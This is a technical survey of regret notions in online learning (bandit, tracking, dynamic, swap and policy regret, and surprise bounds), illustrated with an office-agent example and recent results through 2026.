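In *bandit convex optimisation*, the agent makes a continuous choice, such as the tone of an email, and sees only the loss of the point it played. Gradient descent needs a slope, which can't be determined from a single loss. Abraham Flaxman, Adam Kalai and Brendan McMahan showed in 2005 that the agent can still use gradient descent if it randomly nudges each point it plays and estimates the slope from the resulting loss.

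To estimate the slope at a tone of x, the agent plays x + α or x − α with equal probability. It then divides the observed loss by α, and changes the sign if it played the lower tone. Suppose the loss equals the tone, x is 0.5 and α is 0.01. The estimate is then 51 or −49. These average to the true slope of 1, but each estimate is off by 50. A larger α reduces this noise but makes the agent play further from x.

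According to *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015), this approach has regret of order T^(3/4), which is 1,000 after 10,000 tasks, ignoring constant factors. The paper also proved that regret of order √T is possible, up to a logarithmic factor, when the decision is a single number. Later work extended this rate to decisions made up of several numbers, with an additional factor that grows with the number of them.

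Seeing two losses per round helps far more. If the user rates two drafts, with tones of 0.51 and 0.49, the agent can divide the difference in loss by the difference in tone, which in the example gives exactly 1 every time. When a decision consists of d numbers, the agent draws a random direction, compares the losses on either side and multiplies the result by d. *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (2015) explains that such methods can also optimise a system whose gradients nobody can compute.

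Alekh Agarwal, Ofer Dekel and Lin Xiao introduced two-point feedback in 2010. For strongly convex losses, they proved a bound of order d² ln T on expected regret, but such a bound still allows rare runs with very high regret. They asked whether a logarithmic bound could also hold with high probability. In *Logarithmic High-Probability Regret for Strongly Convex Online Convex Optimization* (March 2026), Ye proved that it can and reduced the leading term to order d ln T.

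The earlier high-probability analysis did not give a logarithmic regret bound because the random errors in the estimated slopes can add up to order √T. Ye's proof offsets these errors against the term that strong convexity subtracts from the regret. This works because the errors matter less as the learner gets closer to the comparator.

The new bound applies to a comparator fixed in advance. Against an adaptive adversary, the best point in hindsight depends on the learner's random draws, so Ye has to cover the whole set with a fine grid and make the bound hold at every grid point, which brings back a factor of d. With d = 100 and T = 10,000 rounds, d ln T is about 921 and d² ln T is about 92,000, so only the first could be informative.

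### Choosing a set of actions

Suppose the agent picks 10 of 100 documents for each briefing, and the user gives one grade to the whole set. There are about 17 trillion possible sets, so EXP3's bound would be useless. But if each document adds a fixed amount to the loss in a given round, the grade for one set is evidence about the sets that overlap it. In 2022, Julian Zimmert and Tor Lattimore proved a regret bound of order √(dT ln(K/δ)) that holds with probability 1 − δ, where d is the number of documents and K the number of sets. Their algorithm still needs a weight for every set if it is run directly.

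*An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) gives an algorithm that matches this regret with one weight per document. The agent picks each set with probability proportional to the product of its documents' weights. It then uses the grade to estimate every document's loss, through a form of importance weighting that accounts for which documents tend to appear together.

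The older algorithm also corrects each set's estimate by an amount that depends on pairs of documents, so the probabilities no longer have this product form. The new algorithm uses a larger correction that is a sum over documents, which preserves the product form. It also keeps each document's probability away from 0 and 1, which prevents extreme estimates. Because the theorem's constant is 160, the bound for this example, with δ = 1%, becomes informative only after about 22 million briefings.

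Bacchiocchi and colleagues also proved that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when δ is small and the horizon is long. This also settled the best high-probability regret for ordinary bandits, which is of order √(KT ln(1/δ)) against an oblivious adversary and √(KT ln(K/δ)) against an adaptive one.

In their construction, the adversary secretly gives some actions a discount, but withdraws each discount once the learner has picked that action 4T/K times. The learner probably misses at least one discounted action, and regret is measured against that action. But a learner that had always picked it would have lost the discount too. The extra regret therefore partly reflects the problem with adaptive adversaries that Arora and colleagues described.

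GPT-6 Astra formalised the work in Lean. Separate instances of the model checked that the formalisation matched the paper, and the researchers reviewed their reports.

### When every hypothesis is incomplete

The agent could also try to learn how the world responds to its actions. The usual guarantees for this approach hold only if one of the agent's hypotheses is completely correct. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) argue that this requirement is unrealistic when the agent's surroundings include other agents as complex as itself. They consider the problem important for AI alignment because an AI system has to learn about its users and other AI systems.

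In *robust bandits*, which Kosoy introduced as "imprecise bandits", a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes for each action, and an adversary may choose a different distribution from the set in every round. A hypothesis can therefore describe the environment only partly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move but can only narrow down what people might do.

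The comparator also changes. An action's value is its expected reward under the worst distribution the true hypothesis allows, and the new comparator, V*, is the highest such value. Regret is T × V* minus the learner's expected total reward.

Suppose the true hypothesis is that emails succeed with a probability between 60% and 90%, and phone calls with a probability between 30% and 100%. Emails have the better worst case, so V* is 0.6, and the theorem guarantees only that a learner with a regret of 200 has at least 5,800 expected successes in 10,000 tasks. If phone calls succeeded every time, a learner that always emailed could miss 4,000 successes and still have no regret by this definition, although ordinary regret would count them.

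There must still be at least one hypothesis whose claims are all true, even if it leaves some things unspecified. If there are several, the guarantee holds for the one with the highest V*, so adding partial hypotheses can raise the guaranteed reward. A hypothesis that allows every outcome is always true, but its V* is the worst-case reward.

With a short list of actions, EXP3 already provides this guarantee, because the best fixed action in hindsight has an expected reward of at least V* per round. The new theory is needed when there are too many actions to try, for example when each action is a complete plan for an episode with many steps. Appel and Kosoy note that regret against the best plan in hindsight can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

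The learner predicts the outcome of each action with a kind of betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's prediction lies outside the set it allows. Total wealth is fixed, so a true hypothesis can't keep profiting, and the predictions must eventually agree with it. For 1,000 hypotheses, the total error (the sum of squared distances between the predictions and the allowed sets) stays below 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. The learner then chooses actions that either earn nearly as much reward as the remaining hypotheses predict or help rule out some of those hypotheses.

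For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, the regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). If H, S and A are all 10, the new bound becomes informative after about a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is too slow to run on large problems.

Kosoy and Pathak found that a fast algorithm can handle the case where actions and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has seen. It repeats the action with the best worst case according to this ellipsoid, with a penalty for outcomes outside it. When the average outcome strays too far outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement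 increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about ln T of them.

A first version of the algorithm repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order T^(2/3). GPT-6 Astra was given the researchers' notes and improved the regret to the best possible rate, √T, up to logarithmic factors.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, finding the best action is NP-hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. The same is true if the actions form a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still computationally hard.

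## Choosing what the learner is compared with

Most of the bounds so far limit *external regret*, which is regret against a single fixed rule or action. But every fixed rule may do badly if the user changes. Suppose rule A is right on the first 5,000 tasks, then the user changes jobs and A is wrong on the remaining 5,000. Rule B is wrong on the first 5,000 tasks and right afterwards, and the other 998 rules are wrong on every second task. Every rule makes 5,000 mistakes, so an agent that always copies A has zero external regret, even though it gets every one of the last 5,000 tasks wrong. Hedge does almost the same, because B loses 7% of its weight on each of the first 5,000 tasks, and A's weight doesn't fall to B's level until the last task.

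### Comparators that change over time

*Tracking regret* compares the learner with any sequence of rules that changes at most s times. Hedge handles changes badly because the weight of a failing rule can fall without limit. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's *Fixed Share* algorithm (1998) adds one step. After each Hedge update, the agent scales the weights so that they add up to 1, takes a fraction α of every weight, and divides the proceeds equally among all N rules:

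new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α/N.

No weight can now fall below α/N. The proof is Hedge's with an extra cost of about ln(N/α)/η each time the comparator moves to a new rule. With the best α and η, the bound that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) prove in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* gives a tracking regret of at most

√((T/2)((s + 1) ln N + s ln(eT/s))).

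For one change in 10,000 tasks, the bound is 347. An agent that knew the date of the change could restart Hedge on that day, for a total of 263. For nine changes, the bound is 840. In the example, the best α is 1/10,000 and the best η is 0.14, so B's weight never falls below one ten-millionth. It catches up with A's after about 116 mistakes instead of 5,000.

When decisions are continuous, the comparator can also drift. *Dynamic regret* compares the learner with any sequence of points, and the bounds depend on the *path length* P, the total distance the sequence travels. The proof for gradient descent needs only one change. When the comparator moves, its squared distance from the learner grows by at most 2D times the length of the move, where D is the diameter of the set. Therefore

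Regret ≤ (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Suppose the user's preferred email tone drifts from one end of the scale to the other five times, so P = 5. The bound is 600 with the earlier step size of 0.01 and 332 with a step size of 0.033. The best step size depends on P, which the agent doesn't know. In *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) solve this by running several copies of the algorithm with different step sizes and combining them much as Hedge combines rules. The resulting regret is of order √(T(1 + P)), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

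A comparator can also be too strong. If P is unlimited, the comparator can choose the best tone for each email separately. When the user's comments are coin tosses, this comparator has no loss and every agent loses about 5,000, so regret no longer distinguishes good agents from bad ones.

### Every stretch of time

A learner can meet a regret bound over the whole run and still do very badly for a week. An agent with a tracking regret of 347 could be wrong on all 300 tasks of one week, even if a single rule was right on all of them. *Interval regret* is the learner's regret on a stretch of consecutive rounds against the best fixed rule for that stretch. A bound on interval regret must hold for every stretch at once.

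Fixed Share has such a bound if the agent tunes it to the right length. On any stretch of at most L tasks, its regret is at most √((L/2) ln(eNL)), which is 45 for 300 tasks. But a learner tuned to 300 tasks overreacts when the best rule isn't changing. If one rule is best for all 10,000 tasks, the same tuning only guarantees a total regret of at most about 820. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) introduced a stricter standard that requires near-optimal regret for every length simultaneously. For convex losses, this means regret of order √L, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithms that achieve it combine learners that started at different times.

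When a learner chooses from a finite list of rules, low regret on every interval also means it does well against a comparator that changes. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, show that this can fail for continuous decisions. Deriving a dynamic regret bound from interval regret alone requires cutting the run into B blocks and treating the comparator as fixed in each. Regret over the blocks adds up to order √(BT), which grows with more blocks. With fewer blocks, the comparator moves further in each, which adds order (P/B)²T when the decisions form a ball. The best choice of B gives a bound of order P^(2/5) T^(3/5). For P = 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is 251, compared with an optimum of 100, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues construct decisions that have dynamic regret this large despite optimal interval regret. They also show how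 to fix this by running the interval algorithm on a larger ball with a modified loss and converting its decisions back.

### Replacing every decision of one kind

Suppose an agent handles 5,000 unpaid invoices and 5,000 urgent faults. It emails clients about invoices and phones them about faults. Only a phone call works for a fault, but any message about an invoice annoys the client, who would have paid anyway. The agent is therefore wrong on all 5,000 invoices. Always phoning or always waiting would also have produced 5,000 mistakes, and always emailing would have produced 10,000. The agent's external regret is therefore zero, even though it would have made no mistakes if it had waited each time it chose to email.

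*Swap regret* detects this. It compares the agent's result with the result it would have got by replacing its actions according to a fixed table, such as "wait instead of emailing, otherwise change nothing". *Internal regret* is the version in which the table may change only one action. In the example, both regrets are 5,000.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn a learner with low external regret into one with low swap regret:

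1. The agent runs one copy of Hedge for each action. The copy for "email" learns what the agent should do when it is about to email.
2. Each copy proposes probabilities for all the actions. The agent looks for probabilities p with a special property: if it draws an action from p and then lets that action's copy choose again, the result still has probabilities p.
3. The agent draws its action from p. It then updates each copy with the observed losses, multiplied by the probability of that copy's action.

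By the property in step 2, the agent's expected loss equals the combined loss of the copies. The copy for "email" has low regret against always waiting, or any other single replacement, so the sum of the copies' regrets bounds the agent's regret against every table. By Hedge's proof, this sum is at most √(TK ln K / 2) for K actions. With full information, 10 actions and 10,000 tasks, the bound is 339, compared with 107 for external regret. With 1,000 actions and the same number of tasks, it is 5,877, which is nearly useless.

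In 2023, two groups found a way to avoid this dependence on K. The method in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) brings a learner's average swap regret down to ε in about (ln K)^(1/ε) rounds, ignoring constants in the exponent. This helps only when the number of actions is enormous. For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, it needs about 250 million rounds, while Blum and Mansour's method needs 345,000. No method can avoid this drawback in general. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) summarises the matching lower bounds, under which a learner either has regret that grows like a power of K or needs a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε. The problem is just as hard when each action is a combination of d yes-or-no choices. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) derives a lower bound of order T/log⁶ T for horizons that are short relative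 to the number of combinations, so regret there is at best barely sublinear.

Recent progress therefore relies on extra structure. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) assumes that the good actions belong to a small unknown set of r actions, and proves a bound of order √(Tr³ log r), which doesn't depend on K. With three good actions among 1,000, this is about 545 over 10,000 rounds, before constants. For convex losses of a single variable, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* lowers the rate from T^(2/3) to √T, up to logarithms. If the table may only apply a linear function to the decisions, *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) proves that d√T is the best possible order for d-dimensional decisions.

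### Calibrated forecasts and equilibria

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the user objects to about 20% of the actions for which it forecast a 20% chance of objection, and likewise for every other forecast. When the loss is squared error, swap regret measures exactly how far a forecaster is from being calibrated. Suppose it forecast p for n actions and the user objected to a fraction q of them. Replacing p with q, the best alternative, would have reduced the total loss by n(p − q)².

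External regret can miss serious overconfidence. Suppose an agent is certain there will be an objection on 5,000 tasks and certain there will be none on another 5,000, and is right on 75% of each group. Its total squared loss is 2,500. The best constant forecast, 50%, has the same loss, so the agent's external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 625, because forecasting 75% and 25% instead would have reduced its loss to 1,875. Calibration alone isn't enough either, since the constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between tasks. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that a randomised forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes.

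Regret also determines which kind of equilibrium several learners approach when they play a repeated game. If all of them have sublinear external regret, their average joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This means that if a mediator drew a combination of actions from this average and privately recommended to each player their part of it, no player could gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the recommendation and take some fixed action. If all of them have sublinear swap regret, play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no player could gain even by deviating after hearing the recommendation. The agent that phones and emails satisfies the first condition but not the second, because whenever it hears "email" it should wait.

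### When the agent's conduct changes the user's reactions

All these measures share external regret's weakness against adaptive adversaries. They score the comparator using the adversary's reactions to the learner, even if the comparator would have provoked different ones. In an extreme case, the office agent's first email makes the user object to everything it does afterwards. The agent then has no regret on the other 9,999 tasks, although the user might have accepted the same actions after a different first email.

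To express this, let the loss in round t depend on all of the learner's actions so far, fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). The two kinds of regret against a fixed action x are then

External regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x),

Policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(x, …, x).

External regret changes only the last action, while policy regret replays the whole sequence with the comparator in charge from the start.

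Arora and colleagues proved that every learner can suffer linear policy regret against an adaptive adversary with unlimited memory. The adversary knows the learner's method, so it knows which first action is most likely. With 10 actions, that action has a probability of at least 10%. If the learner takes it first, every later loss is 1, and otherwise every later loss is 0. The learner's expected loss over 10,000 tasks is therefore at least about 1,000, while a comparator that starts with any other action loses nothing. External regret is zero in either case. Exploration cannot help, because the learner finds out which first action causes the losses only by taking it.

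An adversary can also exploit an algorithm when no first move is fatal. It can simulate EXP3 and set each action's loss to the probability that EXP3 is about to pick it. A learner running EXP3 then moves towards choosing all 10 actions equally often and loses about 0.1 per task, or 1,000 in total. An agent that always took the same action would have sublinear loss, because the simulated EXP3 would learn to avoid that action.

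### Reactions that fade

Learning becomes possible if the adversary has bounded memory. An adversary has memory m if the losses it assigns depend only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a whole batch of rounds. After the first m rounds of a batch, the losses depend only on the current action, so they are the same as if the learner had always played it.

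For example, suppose the user's reaction depends on how the agent handled the current task and the previous one, so m = 1. The agent makes 1,000 choices and keeps each for 10 tasks. It ignores the first task of each batch and gives EXP3 the average loss on the other nine. EXP3's regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 215, which becomes 1,931 when each round counts for nine tasks. The ignored tasks add at most 1,000. The total policy regret is at most 2,931, or 29% of tasks, compared with a bound of 679 on EXP3's external regret. If the user remembers the last 100 tasks, the same calculation gives a bound of about 9,400 over the 10,000 tasks even with the best batch length, so it guarantees very little.

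In general, this method has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that the slower rate is unavoidable with bandit feedback, even if past actions matter only through a penalty of 1 for each switch. In their construction, the losses of two actions follow the same random walk, but one is always lower by T^(−1/3), or 0.046 for 10,000 rounds. A learner that stays with one action sees only the random walk. To find out which action is better, it has to switch about T^(2/3) = 464 times, which adds 464 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it risks losing an extra 0.046 in every round, which also adds up to 464. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) extended the lower bound to losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors.

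With full information, regret of order √T is possible despite switching costs. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that an adversary with a memory of 2 can force regret of order T^(2/3) even with full information, if losses may drift over time. The adversary assigns the loss for each action one round late, so all actions always seem to have the same loss, and the learner sees only the loss of the action it took.

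The exact rate for switching costs with bandit feedback remained open until November 2026, when Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that it is

K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K)

for long horizons, up to a constant. For 10 actions and 10,000 tasks, this is about 275 before constants, compared with 1,000 for the rate that batching gives. The improvement comes from switching at random moments inside a batch and giving more weight to the losses just before and after the switch. The background has hardly changed between those rounds, so most of the difference is due to the actions.

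If decisions are continuous and losses convex, the learner can avoid the slower rate by changing its decisions slowly. Suppose the user reacts to the average tone of the last two emails. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 changes the tone by at most 0.01 per email, so this average differs from the latest email's tone by at most 0.005. Over 10,000 emails, the difference adds at most 50 to the earlier regret bound of 100. This calculation assumes that the agent learns the loss any pair of tones would have produced. The framework in *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (2013) makes the same assumption. Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, extended the idea to losses that depend on the whole past. They achieved policy regret of order √(HT), where H measures the greatest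 influence that past decisions can have on present losses, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

### Opponents with their own aims

A learner cannot always keep both policy regret and external regret low, so policy regret is not simply a stricter version of external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which no learner can do both. If the learner's previous two actions were the same, it earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they were different, it earns 0 whatever it does. Repeating one action for 10,000 rounds earns 5,000, the most any fixed action can earn, so its policy regret is zero. Its external regret is 5,000, because in each round a different action would have earned 1. The only way to lower external regret is to keep changing actions and earn almost nothing.

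Low external regret does imply low policy regret if the other player also uses a learning algorithm, such as Hedge or EXP3, whose choices depend little on the last few rounds. This is a strong restriction, since it excludes any player who reacts promptly to the learner's choices.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, allow opponents to react promptly. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate in every round. Players who minimise external regret end up never cooperating and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat has linear external regret because a player could have gained in every round by betraying a cooperating partner, and external regret does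 not count the retaliation that would have followed. Liu and colleagues define *repeated policy regret*, which compares the learner with a strategy that can itself respond to events. The comparison replays the entire game, including the opponents' responses. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have sublinear regret.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a learner can't achieve sublinear regret of this kind in general unless the comparator changes slowly and both the comparator and the opponents have imperfect memories. Limiting memory to the last round isn't enough if it includes the opponent's own actions. For example, a user who remembers only the last exchange can hold a grudge forever by being curt whenever their last reply was curt. They therefore assume that the influence of past events shrinks exponentially. If the opponents also change their strategies slowly, an efficient algorithm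 reduces average regret to ε in about Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ is the total change in the opponents' and the comparator's strategies. For Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

When each round is an episode of many steps, policy regret can grow with the number of policies, even if the opponent remembers only the learner's current policy and always reacts to it in the same way. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) prove this in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*. With 10 actions, 5 steps and 5 states, there are already 10²⁵ policies. They show that policy regret can be kept to order √T if the opponent also reacts similarly to similar policies. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) obtains the same rate when the learner observes only part of the state, and proves that it is optimal. The algorithm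 learns a model of the world and of the opponent's reactions, and keeps one policy for increasingly long periods, until the data contradict the model. It changes policy so rarely that the opponent's memory adds only a logarithmic term to the regret.

I would not expect these assumptions to hold for the user who never forgives the first email, because that user doesn't forget and reacts differently to two emails that differ in one unfortunate sentence. If an agent can permanently destroy trust, a sublinear policy regret bound therefore requires either evidence that people forgive its mistakes or a way to avoid the ones they won't forgive.

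### Matching the comparator to the question

The table gives the limits for 10,000 tasks. They assume full information except in the last two rows. (Two other comparators appear later: versions of the learner itself, for limiting surprises, and a mentor's own course of action, for mistakes that nobody can undo.)

| Question | Notion of regret | Limit for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Would one fixed rule have done better? | External | 186 for 1,000 rules |
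| Would changing rules at the right time have done better? | Tracking | 347 for one change |
| Would following a drifting preference have done better? | Dynamic | 332 for the tone of emails, with P = 5 |
| Was there a bad week? | Interval | 45 in any 300 tasks |
| Was one kind of decision, or one forecast, regularly wrong? | Swap | 339 for 10 actions |
| Would the user have reacted better to different conduct, if reactions last one more task? | Policy | 2,931 for 10 actions |
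| The same, if the user never forgets? | Policy | No sublinear limit |

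## Turning a regret bound into a limit on surprises

People responsible for an agent usually want to know how often it will do something the user would have objected to, rather than its regret. We can derive a limit on this from a regret bound, but only if we also have a limit on the comparator's own loss.

### Counting rounds with a high loss

A round is a *surprise* if its loss reaches a threshold θ that the designer fixed in advance. The conversion has four steps:

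1. Define the loss so that every event that should count as a surprise has a loss of at least θ.
2. Find a limit L* on the total loss of the best rule in the class.
3. Look up the algorithm's regret bound R for the planned number of rounds.
4. Add L* and R, and divide by θ. The total loss is at most L* + R and each surprise uses up at least θ of it, so there are at most (L* + R)/θ surprises.

For the office agent, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, so θ is 1. If the best of the 1,000 rules is wrong on at most 50 of the 10,000 tasks, the expected number of surprises with Hedge is at most 50 + 186 = 236, or 2.4% of tasks. This count includes harmless actions that the agent dropped. A designer who is confident that L* is at most 50 can lower the limit to 83 by tuning Hedge to that number.

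Step 1 takes some care when losses are graded, because harmless losses add up and raise the limit. Suppose the user rates every action from 0 (fine) to 1 (unacceptable), and a rating of 0.5 counts as a surprise. If the best rule has a harmless loss of 0.05 on every task, L* is 500 and the limit is 1,372 surprises, although the best rule causes none. With a list of rules, the designer can fix this by replacing the ratings with a loss of 1 for every surprise and 0 for everything else. L* is then 0 and the limit falls to 186. This usually doesn't work for continuous decisions, because a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 isn't convex.

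The learner also has to observe its loss. *Handling adversarial errors*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates this with an AI that has to decide whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. A checker compares the answer with the AI's answers for the two halves of the range, picks one half at random and repeats the process until one number is left, which a person can check. If the AI is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its answer for the whole range is wrong, but a check reaches the number 1 on average once in 8,000 attempts. The AI may therefore give thousands of wrong answers before it receives a correction.

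The same problem arises if the user reviews a random 1% of the office agent's tasks. Hedge then learns from about 100 tasks. Its regret on those tasks is at most 18.6, but each one represents 100 tasks, so the regret bound for all 10,000 is 1,860. The limit on surprises rises from 236 to about 1,910.

Step 2 is the hardest, because the regret proof provides no information about L*. We can find L* after the last task by counting each rule's mistakes, but a limit promised before the first task needs evidence about tasks that haven't arrived yet. If a rule was wrong on 5 of the last 1,000 tasks, 50 mistakes in the next 10,000 is a reasonable estimate, provided the tasks stay similar. The regret bound doesn't need that assumption, but a limit on surprises based on this estimate does.

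### From an average to 99% confidence

The limit of 236 applies to the average number of surprises over the agent's random draws, so a single run can have more. Markov's inequality gives a crude limit for single runs, because a quantity that can't be negative has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 100 times its average. Here, the 1% limit would be 23,600 surprises, more than twice the number of tasks.

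A much better limit is available for Hedge. According to *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025), its regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2) + √((T/2) ln(1/δ))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For δ = 1%, the second term is 152, so with 99% probability there are at most 388 surprises. Higher confidence costs little. For a failure probability of one in a million, the second term is 263.

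The second term comes from Azuma's inequality. The agent's loss on a task is 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise. If it is wrong with probability q, the difference between its loss and q is zero on average, whatever happened before. Over many tasks these differences mostly cancel, and the inequality limits how far their sum is likely to be from zero. The argument requires that the user's reaction not depend on the agent's current draw. Hedge's expected bound needs the same condition, which *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting* (2014) states explicitly. L* must also be at most 50 on whatever sequence results. The 99% accounts only for bad luck in the agent's draws, not for a mistake in the argument for L*.

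Azuma's inequality is too pessimistic for an agent that is rarely wrong, because it treats every prediction like a coin toss. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* points to Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the draws. A task with mistake probability q has variance at most q, so the total variance is at most 236. The extra term then falls from 152 to about 48, and the limit from 388 to 284. If Hedge is tuned to 50 mistakes, the limit at 99% confidence is 112.

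### Counting bad forecasts

An agent that forecasts probabilities can also measure each surprise by its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, expressed in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the agent forecasts a 5% chance of an objection and the user objects, the surprisal is 3.0 nats.

Suppose each of the 1,000 rules gives a probability of an objection for every task. A *Bayesian mixture* starts with a prior weight for each rule and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each task, it multiplies every rule's weight by the probability that rule gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The probability the mixture gives to a whole sequence of reactions is the sum, over all rules, of the prior weight wᵢ times the rule's probability for the sequence. A sum of positive terms is at least as large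 as any one of them. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

total surprisal of the mixture ≤ total surprisal of rule i + ln(1/wᵢ).

For 1,000 equally weighted rules, the last term is 6.9 nats, regardless of the number of tasks. The inequality holds on every sequence.

If one rule predicts every reaction with certainty and is always right, the mixture's total surprisal is at most 6.9 nats. The mixture can therefore give the actual reaction a probability below 5% on at most two tasks. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) uses the same inequality to show that the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong outcomes add up to at most 6.9 across all tasks.

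If the user's reactions are partly random, even a correct model will assign low probability to some events that occur. Suppose the user objects on each task with a probability of 10%, independently of everything else. A forecaster who knows this still sees about 1,000 objections in 10,000 tasks, each with a surprisal of 2.3 nats. No learner can avoid these, so it makes more sense to count the tasks on which the forecast is far from the true probability.

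The usual measure of this distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average extra surprisal from using the forecast instead of the true probability. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of about 28% or 1.7% has a divergence of 0.1 nats. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the expected divergences of all rounds add up to the expected logarithm of a ratio, namely the true probability of the whole sequence divided by the mixture's. If the truth is one of the rules, this logarithm is never more than ln(1/w), where w is the true rule's prior weight. The expected number of tasks on which the forecast differs from the truth by at least c nats is therefore at most

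ln(1/w)/c.

For 1,000 equally weighted rules and c = 0.1, this is 69 tasks, even if the agent runs forever.

The limit of 69 is on an average over the user's random reactions and doesn't hold on every sequence. For example, suppose a mixture contains two models with equal weight. In the first, the user has a 50% chance of objecting to each action, and in the second, the user never objects. The first model is true, but the user happens to accept the first ten actions, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The mixture then gives the true model a weight of only 0.1% and forecasts a 0.05% chance of an objection, when the real chance is 50%. If the user accepted all 10,000 actions, which is possible but extremely unlikely, the forecast would be far from the truth on almost every task.

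High confidence is therefore more expensive here than for Hedge. Markov's inequality, which *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) uses for this count, turns 69 into 6,908 tasks at 99% confidence. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves that with probability 1 − δ, the total divergence is at most

e × ln(6/δ) × (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)).

For the office agent, the limit is 212 nats at 99% confidence, so at most 2,122 tasks can have a divergence of 0.1 or more. The same paper constructs a pair of models for which any such limit must grow with the square of ln(1/δ). The extra term for Hedge grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ).

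An agent that predicts whichever reaction its forecast makes more likely also makes few unnecessary mistakes. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the expected number of extra mistakes, compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, is at most on the order of the square root of the informed predictor's expected number of mistakes. If the informed predictor makes 1,000 mistakes, the agent makes at most about 32 more, ignoring constant factors. But unlike Hedge's bound, all the results about distance from the truth require the true probabilities to be on the list.

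### Counting broken constraints

A designer can also separate an agent's task from the limits it should not overstep. In *constrained online convex optimisation*, each round has a convex loss and a convex constraint, and the learner sees both only after it has acted. The learner tries to minimise both its regret against the best fixed decision that satisfies every round's constraint and its *cumulative constraint violation*, the sum of the amounts by which it oversteps the constraints. If this sum is at most V, the learner oversteps by θ or more in at most V/θ rounds.

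*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) distinguishes a strict sum of the violations from a weaker one, in which a round well inside the limit makes up for a round outside it. Only the strict sum is useful for counting surprises, because an agent shouldn't be able to compensate for one overpayment with several small payments.

This conversion assumes that some comparator never breaks a constraint, so it doesn't need L*. If the office agent can decline tasks, the rule that declines everything is always such a comparator. But if no other rule avoids all objections, the regret compares the agent only with a rule that does no work. Allowing comparators that satisfy the constraints only on average over the whole run would avoid this problem, but *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) recounts a 2009 result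 by Shie Mannor and colleagues that no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation against such comparators.

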